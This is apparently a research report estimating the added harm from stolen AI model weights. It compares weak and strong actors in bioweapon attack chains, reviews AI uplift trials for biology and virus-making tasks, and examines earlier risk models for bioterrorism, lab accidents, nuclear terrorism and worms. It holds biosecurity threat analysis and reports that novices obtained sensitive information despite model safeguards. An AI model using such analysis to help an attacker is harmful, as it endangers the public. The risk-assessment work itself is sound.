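Each extra step eliminates nine tenths of the weak actors' successes but only one tenth of the strong actors'. Strong actors have more successes in total when (strong actors' chance of passing a step ÷ weak actors' chance)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of steps, exceeds the ratio of weak actors to strong ones. Here 9ⁿ first exceeds 10,000 at the fifth step.

*Who Should We Fear More* reaches a similar result with a continuous range of actors. If an event occurs, the expected perpetrator is a highly powered actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest step limits every actor the most.

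An AI model could shorten the chain or, with much the same effect, raise the chance of passing each step. If a model's help raised the weak actors' chance of passing each of five steps from 10 to 30 percent, their expected successes would rise from 1 to 243, against 5.9 for the strong actors. The number of steps means little in itself, because any step can be divided into two. The comparison depends on the gap between the weak and strong actors' chances of completing the whole chain.

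Neither of the model's assumptions concerns intent. In the five-step row, strong actors succeed about six times as often as weak ones, but weak actors would still be the more likely perpetrators if they were seven times as willing to try to build a weapon and release it. Righetti's rates for individuals show how uncertain that willingness is, and the record of state programmes leaves at least as much uncertainty about states.

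### The case for one very hard step

In 2023 Montague used Sandberg and Nelson's last finding to argue against the fear of weak actors. He credits them with the view that weak actors make up most of the danger, which is closer to their warning about short chains than to their main result. He himself argues that an engineered agent could cause a global catastrophe only if it spread by itself and had properties new to the people defending against it. But how a new agent spreads depends overwhelmingly on human bodies and behaviour, and hardly at all on features its designer controls. A designer therefore can't predict how it will spread and would need new real-world evidence after every change.

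Montague judges this step to be tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. In the last example, suppose weak actors have a one in 10 million chance of passing one of the five steps and strong actors have a one in ten chance. The weak actors' expected successes drop from 243 to 0.00008, while the strong actors still have about 0.66. Montague therefore rules out individuals and very small groups. He thinks states broadly avoid these weapons because they have easier ways to make war. That leaves mid-sized groups, large enough to pay for the work and hostile enough to want the result, such as Aum Shinrikyo and the Rajneesh movement.

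Such groups could hardly steal a frontier model from a company that can stop criminal syndicates. They would get one through a leak or from a state, so on Montague's view the proxy branch deserves more attention than most estimates give it. He also argues that no AI, however capable, could get past the hard step by reasoning, because the designer lacks data. If he is right, a stolen model would give little help even to the groups he worries about.

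Montague's factor of tens of thousands is his own judgement, and no experiment or record supports it. He offers a theory because there is no empirical data on how well modern methods would work for an attacker. His conclusion also covers only new agents, while Righetti's estimate assumes that the attacker makes a known virus, whose ability to spread has already been observed. Montague replies that known diseases are much less dangerous because defenders understand them, but an epidemic far smaller than a global catastrophe can still exceed Righetti's threshold of 10,000 deaths. Montague also rules out designing a catastrophic agent by mistake, but he treats the escape of a natural pathogen from a laboratory as a separate problem.

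### Which actors deserve the attention

Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, and Nelson argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) that AI safety work treats a lone terrorist with a virus as the main threat and neglects states and organised groups. They say this is partly because companies know what their models can do and how people use them but lack the classified intelligence about who wants a weapon, while governments have that intelligence but lack the companies' knowledge. They add that tests built around pandemic viruses give little information about other weapons, some of which could kill many people without starting an epidemic.

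Researchers who focus on individuals start by asking who gains most from AI. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that language models could soon drastically lower the informational barriers to an attack, and cites assessments that they are close to giving novices meaningful help. Righetti focused on lone attackers partly for the same reason. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* also says the risk depends on whom the tools help most, and notes that the average American mass shooter has no special expertise or access to resources.

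A third view is that neither group is likely to try. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, asks why a disturbed loner would take up biology when he could buy a rifle, why Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would need AI to develop a novel weapon when older ones would serve, and which existing terrorist group has such aims. These are good questions about intent, and the answers in the published estimates are mostly guesses. His doubts about capability are less convincing, because he assumes that a model would mainly collect published information, whereas developers now rate their models as able to give novices serious help. He also accepts that AI could help with three of the five tasks on a list by the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg, but considers the first and last out of its reach.

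The dispute matters less for stolen weights than for a company's public service, because the work on novices applies mainly if the weights leak. If the thief keeps the copy, the relevant actors are a government and the groups it supports, and companies know least about them.

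## How much the model adds to what an actor can already produce

A government that steals a model and decides to build a weapon might have been able to build it anyway. The estimate should therefore include only the increase in its chance of success due to the model, which is *s*₁ − *s*₀ in the added-harm formula. Researchers have tried to measure uplift with written plans, computer tasks and one large laboratory trial, mostly with novices and small groups of scientists. No known published trial involves a state programme. The results are usually reported as ratios, but the formula uses a difference, so they can't be entered directly.

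### Difference and ratio

Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 to 11 percent, and a state team's chance from 80 to 90 percent (invented figures). If they are equally willing to try and to release the result, the model adds the same expected harm in both cases, because each chance rises by ten percentage points. But the model multiplies the novice's chance by 11 and the state team's by about 1.1.

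To turn a ratio into a difference, the estimator needs the baseline:

*s*₁ − *s*₀ = *s*₀ × (ratio − 1)

If a model multiplies an actor's chance of success by 1.4, it adds 0.4 percentage points to a 1 percent chance and 8 points to a 20 percent chance. The same ratio can't apply to a baseline of 80 percent, because the result would be 112 percent, so an estimator can infer very little about a state actor from a ratio for novices.

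Statisticians often compare odds instead, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because doubling the odds never produces a probability above 100 percent. Doubling them raises a 1 percent chance to 2 percent, a 40 percent chance to 57 percent and a 90 percent chance to 95 percent, gains of 1, 17 and 5 points. If a model's help worked this way, which nobody has shown, it would add most for actors who already had a fair chance but often failed, such as the groups of specialists whose unaided chance Righetti's source put at 40 to 50 percent. It would add less for a novice or a strong state programme.

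### Where each actor starts

Anterola and colleagues sort biological attackers into four tiers: a novice with basic scientific training, a semi-skilled person with roughly a master's degree, an expert team with doctorates and a laboratory, and a state programme.

Novices mainly lack knowledge. They don't know which steps to take or why an attempt has failed, and a model can explain both. They start with so little ability that they have a great deal of room to improve, but they also lack practice, equipment and money, which a model can't give them. An expert team already knows most of what a novice has to learn, so a model saves it time and helps in neighbouring fields in which none of its members has trained.

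The baseline, meaning the chance that an actor succeeds without the model, depends on the weapon as well as the actor. A state programme has trained staff, laboratories and the money to try again after a failure. If another programme has made the same weapon before, the state's baseline may be so high that a model would mostly speed up the work. But even a well-funded programme may fail at a weapon that nobody has made, and a model that supplied new ideas could raise its chance of success considerably.

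Anterola and colleagues consider state programmes outside the scope of both Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical level. This is another reason a model below those thresholds could still help a state.

### Plans and protocols on paper

In 2023, three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack, and the researchers concluded that language models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) object in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the study had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND's 2024 planning exercise included one. Its 45 participants, who varied in their knowledge of biology and of language models, worked in groups with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The groups with the model did not score significantly higher. In OpenAI's experiment with 100 participants,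 the one Walsh used, those with the model did not score significantly higher either.

These results are out of date because they concern models several generations old. A study of 45 people could also have missed a moderate effect. Peppin and colleagues point out that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in most of the early studies. The consulting firm Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024 and graded later trials for Anthropic.

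In Anthropic's human uplift trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had only 8 to 10 people. The results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025.

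Anthropic also tested people with much more training. It asked scientists with doctorates to write a step-by-step protocol for making a virus that is difficult to make, and graded the protocols with a rubric that Deloitte had designed. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that scientists with Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as their control group, and scientists with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as theirs. The ratios hardly differ, but the differences do:

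| Model | Time allowed | Score with model | Control score (calculated) | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 0.33 |

The control group in the later trial also did better, probably because it had twice as much time. That kept the ratio down even though the gain in points grew by about half.

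Neither number measures the difference in the chance of making a virus. Anthropic notes that a single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable, and the protocols written with Opus 4.5 contained 5.8 of them on average, against 8.4 with Opus 4. If such failures occurred at random, about 0.3 percent of the Opus 4.5 protocols would have none, against about 0.02 percent of the Opus 4 protocols. In that simplified case, the score rises by a third while the share of workable protocols rises thirteenfold, though it stays below 1 percent. Scores can therefore understate or overstate a change in the chance of success. Anthropic adds that a protocol's quality on paper may correlate poorly with results in a laboratory.

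Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic had set two results that it would treat as an important signal: scores more than twice as high with the model as without it, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18. Claude Opus 4.6's results were further from both thresholds than Opus 4.5's. Anterola and colleagues report that evaluators found Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, but warn that these small trials lack confidence intervals. Claude Mythos Preview then appeared to pass both thresholds. *Section 2*, an online summary of its April 2026 system card, reports that participants using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures. The control group scored 0.27 and the arm labelled "agentic Mythos Preview" scored 0.68, a ratio of 2.5. These results can be compared with the thresholds only if Anthropic kept the same scale. In separate assessments of Mythos Preview, evaluators judged no plan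 both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

### Tasks on a computer

Language models help novices most with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the sets, using the internet but no models and spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. The novices with models outscored them on three of the four.

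Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. People who don't know a field have trouble asking the right questions and recognising a good answer. A state with trained operators would have less of this trouble, so the novices' results may understate what it could get out of a stolen model.

Almost 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the safeguards. Stealing the weights in mid-2025 would therefore have given an attacker little extra access to this kind of knowledge. Developers have since added much stricter biology filters, so a stolen copy now gives more information than the public service.

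### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether help from AI models works in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone towards stated goals, without instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together represented the process of making a virus, and three of them formed the core sequence. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

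Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps into which the researchers divided the work.

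Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimate that a model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The same analysis gives 1.32 for the sequence of three core tasks as a whole. The ratio for the sequence can't be found by cubing 1.42, which would give 2.9, because the chain rule requires the ratio among people who have already passed the earlier tasks, and 1.42 describes everyone attempting a task.

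The raw ratio for the core sequence is nearly useless because its interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference in percentage points is more precise. A standard approximation from the published counts puts it between about 10 points worse with the model and 7 points better. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, built his scenario on a gain of 10 points within three months. The experts and superforecasters surveyed before the trial expected a gain of 15 points, from 12 to 27 percent. Both gains lie outside the interval, though the trial covered only mid-2025 models and eight weeks of work.

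If a model multiplied every group's laboratory success by the pooled estimate of 1.42 and left intent unchanged, the central values in Righetti's chain would give about 1,800 added deaths a year. The top of the pooled range, 2.62, would give about 7,000. The gains Righetti assumed give about 16,000 with intent unchanged. The first two figures are only a rough guide because they apply a result for novices to biologists, who account for most of the baseline risk.

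The trial doesn't measure an attacker's actual chance of success. The organisers provided a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. They also paid participants to keep coming, whereas Righetti estimates that most people soon give up, so a model that speeds people up could raise success more outside the trial than it did inside.

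Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and models have improved since their trial. Experts average 22 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the strongest models in the trial but available only for its last few days, scored 43 percent, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent in September 2026. No laboratory trial of comparable size with a 2026 model is known, so the effect of this improvement on novices' success remains unmeasured.

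### Why better planning may change little

The same generation of models made novices four times as accurate at a computer and had no clear effect on whether they finished the core laboratory tasks. The participants and tasks differed, but the chain formula makes such a gap unsurprising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success requires knowing what to do and then being able to do it:

| Actor and weapon | Knowing | Doing | Both | Difference | Ratio |
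|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, known weapon | 20% → 80% | 2% | 0.4% → 1.6% | 1.2 points | 4 |
| State, known weapon | 95% → 99% | 80% | 76% → 79% | 3 points | 1.04 |
| State, new weapon | 10% → 30% | 50% | 5% → 15% | 10 points | 3 |

The novice's knowledge improves by 60 points, but the chance of a weapon rises by only 1.2 points because hardly anyone gets through the practical work. A state has people who can do that work, so any gain in knowledge raises its chance of a weapon by nearly as much, but it has almost nothing left to learn about a known weapon.

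If the novice's chance of doing the practical work rose from 2 to 10 percent, the same help with planning would add 6 percentage points to the overall chance of success instead of 1.2. Anterola and colleagues see early signs of such a change in systems that pair AI with laboratory robots, or with smart glasses that guide a person through an experiment. None of the work they cite shows anyone making a weapon from start to finish.

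### Is hands-on skill really a barrier?

Many biologists think laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. If they are right, a chatbot can't give a novice the most important part of what the work requires. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too much on this idea and may create a false sense of security.

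One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who performed complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also discuss past efforts to document how to make viruses, and identify elements of technical success that a language model can describe. They questioned three models from 2024, one of them openly available, and report that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus from synthetic DNA.

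The bomb shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work alone, but that work was chemistry, not biology, and we can't tell from one success how many others tried and failed. Accurate guidance from a model is not evidence that a novice could follow it, and no novice did so in their test. Peppin and colleagues object more generally that information is only an early stage of an attack, and they cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that company tests are not strong evidence that amateurs could succeed, largely because the tests leave out physical obstacles. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight those obstacles deserve, and still thinks that Anthropic was largely right to tighten its safeguards as a precaution.

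The laboratory trial offers evidence for both sides of the debate over tacit skill. More than nine in ten novices failed the core sequence, with or without a model, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn practical work better by watching than by reading. Yet more than half of the novices without a model learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit skill. Some failures on other tasks had little to do with manual skill, because the models often recommended the wrong materials and participants couldn't tell. A better model might make fewer such mistakes.

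Brent and McKelvey are probably right that tacit skill is a weaker barrier than many assessments assume, but they don't appear to have shown that it is weak. Anthropic has said that it is unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theory, and that its best estimates of real-world uplift come from a probabilistic model rather than direct measurement. The dispute mainly affects the leak route and the less skilled proxies.

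### What a state programme could gain

Anthropic's clearest statement about capable actors concerns Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026. According to *Claude Fable 5*, an online copy of the system card, the company thinks the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it has no safeguards, as would be the case for a thief. Anthropic does not quantify "significantly", which could mean adding 1 percentage point to a state's chance of success or 20.

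Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that specialists in biological defence worked with a version with its safeguards removed and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Of the three chemists, two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert and one gave it a 0.

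In a separate exercise, five teams, each with a biologist and a language-model specialist, had 16 hours to design a defence for a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The plant-disease specialists' plans scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. This suggests that a state short of specialists could partly make up for the shortage with a model. But all five teams had the model, so the exercise didn't measure how much it added, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

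The same card lists weaknesses that matter more for a new weapon than for a known one. The model rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design however people prompted it. It also gave optimistic plans, presented guesses as figures, and made errors of scale that users caught only if they knew how to challenge it. A state's experts would catch more of these errors than a novice would, so they would gain more from the same model. But a state has the most to gain from help with a weapon nobody has made, and a model that rarely produces new ideas is little help there.

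These ratings may be too low. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, the outside assessment of Anthropic's September decision, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls below CB-2. But its reviewers note that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and estimate that the human competitors in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources. They also criticise Anthropic for not disclosing any independent check of its biological findings.

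Saving time is the best-supported gain for a state, and the formula has no place for it. Suppose a government will build a weapon with or without the model, and the model brings it forward by one year. Its chance of success is the same in both cases, so the formula gives no added harm. But the weapon exists for an extra year, during which someone could use it or let it escape. With a 0.1 percent chance of release in that year (an invented figure, like the one-year saving) and the epidemic figures from the worked example, the extra year adds

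0.001 × 0.20 × 2,500,000 = 500

expected deaths. Multiplying by the worked example's 0.02 for intent gives 10 deaths per theft, a fifth of what the example found for the state route. For a government that already intends to build the weapon, the full 500 applies.

### The comparison that a theft requires

Most of these trials compare a model with the internet alone, not with the slightly older models a thief could use anyway. Anthropic's protocol trials allow a rough correction. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by 0.22 over the internet alone, and Opus 4.5, released six months later, raised them by 0.33. For someone who already had Opus 4, the newer model would have added about 0.10, a third of its gain over the internet. If the chance of success scaled the same way, and the worked example's 0.05 came from a trial against the internet, the corrected figure would be about 0.016, and the estimate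 for the state route would fall from 50 deaths per theft to about 16.

Some new models improve much more than others, though. Claude Mythos Preview appeared only two months after Opus 4.6, and participants who used it made a third fewer critical failures than those who used Opus 4.6. A thief who steals a model just after a jump like that gains much more over the older models than a thief who steals a minor update.

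## How earlier estimates of this kind fared

Nobody can yet compare an estimate for stolen weights with an outcome. But analysts have applied chain models to other rare disasters, and others have spent twenty years criticizing the results in detail. The closest cases are estimates for bioterrorism, accidents in virus laboratories, nuclear terrorism and computer worms.

### Bioterrorism: 28 agents and 17 stages

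In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by the deaths terrorists might cause with them. DHS borrowed the method from nuclear reactor safety. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, part of a 2008 review that DHS had requested, describes an event tree that starts with the decision to attack and branches at each later stage, such as the choice of target, production, or interception by the authorities. Each path through the 17 stages is one scenario. DHS treated each scenario separately and added up the results for each agent.

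The largest tree had 192,928 scenarios. A typical scenario had a probability of about one in 10 billion and would kill tens of thousands of people. If every scenario were that unlikely, their probabilities would add up to only about one in 50,000, so either the total risk was tiny or a small minority of much more likely scenarios made up nearly all of it. Readers could not tell which, because DHS reported each result only as a share of the total for all agents. The review committee pointed out that none of the reported results would change if better alarms and quarantine cut the deaths from every agent by two-thirds.

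In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that removing this step was as easy as pushing a button, and that the White House officials who used the ranking wanted relative risk. Relative risk may be enough for deciding which vaccine to develop first, but it doesn't help in deciding how much to spend on guarding weights, because that depends on the absolute number of deaths.

The committee also found mistakes in the mathematics. If terrorists keep attacking until somebody stops them, and each further attack has a 90 percent chance of getting through (the committee's illustrative figure), the expected number of attacks is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The formula in the assessment gave 1.25, and a later version from the contractor gave 91. DHS multiplied this number by the deaths per attack, so any such error changed the result by the same factor. DHS answered that only one of the alleged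 errors was real, that this error had not affected the results, and that the department had since corrected it.

### Attackers who respond to defences

The committee's main objection was that DHS gave each terrorist decision a fixed probability, as an engineer does for a valve that might fail. If scientists discovered that one agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the estimated probability that terrorists would choose it would stay the same. The committee wanted DHS to derive these probabilities from a model of what attackers are trying to achieve instead of relying on expert guesses.

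An invented example shows how much this can matter. The tree had eight kinds of target and 28 agents, or 224 combinations. Suppose that one combination would kill 100,000 people and each of the others 1,000. An attacker equally likely to choose any combination would kill about 1,400 people on average, while one who knew which was worst and chose it would kill 100,000.

*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. It argues that experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as the target and of planes as the weapon, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. The analogy is only partly right, because most specific plans do deserve a small probability in advance, and the total over all plans need not be small. The estimate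 comes out too low when the analyst spreads probability over plans that a competent attacker would reject.

Two years later, Ezell and colleagues (2010), including Bennett, who had managed the DHS assessment, defended the traditional approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They recommended multiplying together the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the consequences, and saw no fundamental difference between conditional probabilities for terrorists and for natural hazards. Brown, who had sat on the review committee, and Cox (2011) replied with a worked example in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*.

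In their example, an attacker can attempt only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, and may be able to find out in advance whether a plan would work. The table gives the resulting expected deaths. In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both plans would work.

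| What the attacker can test | No defence | Guard A | Guard B | Guard both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 600,000 | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Plan B only | 720,000 | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans | 720,000 | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

An analyst who works only from the published odds uses the first row and guards B. If the attacker can test plan B, guarding both saves more lives (576,000 against 540,000). A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn does best to guard both, because the worst case is then 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000. Brown and Cox call this kind of reasoning robust optimisation and recommend it over a single best guess about the attacker.

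They also argue that better information for attackers may reduce the threat, because an attacker who can test both plans will find 28 percent of the time that neither would work, and give up. By their own figures, however, the defender is worse off, because expected deaths without any defence rise from 600,000 to 720,000. The chance of an attempt falls from 100 to 72 percent, but every attempt now succeeds, compared with 60 percent before. A stolen model that only helped a team discard bad plans would raise the team's chance of success in the same way, without making any plan easier to carry out.

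DHS replied to the committee that the intelligence analysts who supplied its probabilities had already considered what terrorists want and how they decide, which one committee member had agreed was possible. It also thought it unrealistic to assume that attackers always find the deadliest option, since the US government itself could not always predict the consequences of an attack after a decade of modelling. Both points are fair, but a probability that takes account of the attacker's reasoning holds only for the defences the analyst had in mind. DHS would therefore need new judgements after every major change in defences, and a main purpose of the model is to predict the effect of such changes.

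The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* suggested three alternatives: a decision tree in which the attacker picks the most damaging branch, a game-theoretic model, and a three-stage model. In the last, the government invests in defences, the attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack, and the government limits the damage with what it has bought. The report acknowledges that none of these may be adequate alone. An estimator can still learn something by running a simple model with fixed probabilities for the attacker's choices, then another with an attacker who maximises damage. If the two results are close, the attacker's reasoning hardly affects the estimate; if they are far apart, it accounts for most of the uncertainty.

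In its interim report, the National Academies committee called the method adequate but incomplete. In its final report, it said that nobody should base decisions on the method until DHS had corrected the faults. The committee said in the interim report that it had worked from briefings alone because the assessment had not arrived in time. DHS says its records show that it sent copies to the chair and another key member about three months before that report came out. DHS nevertheless accepted most of the committee's recommendations and disputed mainly the conclusion that the 2006 results were unusable.

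The same problem affects the theft link. Suppose a thief has a 60 percent chance of success by one method and a 50 percent chance by another (invented figures), and tries only the better one. If the company blocks the first method, the thief will switch to the second, and the chance of theft will fall only to 50 percent. An estimator who treats the thief's choice of method as fixed would expect it to fall to zero.

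### Laboratory accidents

Published estimates for laboratory accidents have differed by a factor of millions. This is despite the fact that a chain model should suit accidents better than attacks, because accidents involve no attacker who adapts to defences.

The dispute concerns research on potential pandemic pathogens, which *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) describes as agents that may be highly contagious and highly deadly and are not currently present in people. Some virologists wanted to study bird flu viruses by making them transmissible between mammals. In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated how likely such work was to cause a pandemic by accident.

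The estimate had only a few steps, starting with the rate of staff infections recorded at high-containment laboratories, about 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. Models of outbreaks put the chance that one infected worker would start extensive spread at 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying the two gives a chance of extensive spread of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year. The estimate put deaths from a pandemic at between 2 million and 1.4 billion. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, reproduces a summary of the results, which puts the expected deaths at 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year.

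The lower figure doesn't follow from the inputs, whether or not those inputs are right. A 0.01 percent chance of 2 million deaths is 200 expected deaths, and only the higher probability gives 2,000. A second version, based on infections per worker, has the same problem. Its low inputs of 0.05 percent and 2 million deaths give 1,000, not the 10,000 in the summary.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had carried out experiments of this kind, started from the same infection data in 2015 and concluded that his laboratory would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. He reached this figure by allowing for the special precautions in his laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range corresponds to once in 1,000 to 10,000 years, which is 3 million to 33 million times as often. Klotz disputed Fouchier's calculation in a published reply the same year.

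The size of the gap shows how much the precautions would have to achieve. Seven independent safety measures that each cut the risk tenfold would together cut it by a factor of 10 million. But the measures are not independent if one event, such as a worker mistaking a dangerous sample for a harmless one, can defeat several of them. Records can't show how much the precautions reduce the risk either. If they made infections a thousand times rarer than the average (an invented figure), a single laboratory would average one infection in about 500,000 years. The estimated reduction therefore rests on judgement, even though the average rate comes from recorded infections.

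A third estimate, by the contractor Gryphon Scientific, was in between. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the chance of a pandemic from an accident in this research at 0.002 to 0.1 percent a year for the whole United States. The top of that range equals the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for a single laboratory. The paper then doubles Gryphon's figure to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year. Both multipliers are rough. The doubling assumes, following Gryphon, that misuse is about as serious a risk as accidents, and the factor of four assumes that a quarter of the work takes place in the United States.

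The unit also affects how alarming an estimate sounds. A 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory-year may look negligible, but it adds up to about 1 to 10 percent for an illustrative programme of ten laboratories working for ten years. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, conclude that even a moderately sized programme would put many lives at risk. After finishing their assessment, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), two of Gryphon's staff, called for basic research on biosafety in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents*. Such research could narrow the dispute, because much of the gap comes from one link that researchers can study without a pandemic.

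### Nuclear terrorism

In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), Matthew Bunn estimated a 29 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years, as a numerical example using one plausible set of inputs. His model covers the number of capable groups, their attempts to steal or buy a weapon or nuclear material, and the chance that they build and deliver a bomb. The expected loss was $1.17 trillion over the decade, or $117 billion a year, which implies about $4 trillion per attack.

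The political scientist John Mueller reached a very different answer in *Atomic Obsession* (2009). He listed 20 tasks that a terrorist group would have to complete and gave it a generous 50 percent chance at each. The chance of completing all 20 is then 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. With a one in three chance at each task, it is about one in 3.5 billion.

Mueller's figure is per attempt and Bunn's is per decade, which explains part of the difference. Bunn's 29 percent comes to about 3.4 percent a year. At one in a million per attempt, terrorists would have to make more than 35,000 attempts a year to match it, so the gap must come from the chance of success per attempt. Suppose groups make one serious attempt every two years (an invented rate). Each attempt then needs a 6.8 percent chance of success to give Bunn's figure, and Mueller's 20 tasks produce that if the average chance at each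 is 87 percent instead of 50. Whether a nuclear attack is likely or almost impossible therefore depends on whether a capable group that has completed the earlier tasks completes the next one nine times in ten or half the time.

Neither author had much evidence about that number. Mueller assumed a 50 percent chance of success at each of the 20 tasks, which sounds generous for any one of them, but a group that has already completed ten difficult tasks is probably much better than average at the eleventh. Bunn's estimate depends on a few broad judgements about groups and thefts, which are harder to relate to specific obstacles.

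Twenty years without an attack don't settle whether Bunn or Mueller was right. If Bunn's rate had stayed constant, the chance of no attack between 2006 and 2026 would have been 0.71², or about 50 percent. On Mueller's view, it would have been close to 100 percent. The absence of an attack is therefore only about twice as likely on Mueller's view as at Bunn's rate, and the ratio is smaller if better security at nuclear sites has lowered the risk since 2006, as Bunn hoped.

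Bunn argued that even a far smaller risk than the one he estimated would justify a broad range of protective measures. That holds for a risk a hundred times smaller, where the expected loss would still exceed $1 billion a year. But at Mueller's first figure, each attempt adds only about $4 million in expected loss. An estimate can therefore support spending across a very wide range of inputs without supporting it across the whole range that serious people defend.

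### Computer worms

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have a record of real attacks, unlike the other disasters. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate how much damage AI would add if it helped more people make worms that encrypt or destroy data. They put the cost of two 2017 worms at about $1 billion for WannaCry and about $10 billion for NotPetya, and think either could have caused about $100 billion in damage with modest changes.

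Their chain has three factors: how capable attackers are, how willing they are, and how much damage an attack does. They consider the main bottleneck to be "elite exploits", tools that can break into widely used software without any mistake by the user. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published such tools developed by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. By the end of June, the makers of both worms had used them.

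This may be the best historical parallel to the leak route, because a state lost control of a secret capability and other people soon did great damage with it. The most harmful users of the leaked tools appear to have been other states, since Western governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. The worked example's leak route uses Righetti's figure for lone attackers, so it would leave out a leak that helped a second government.

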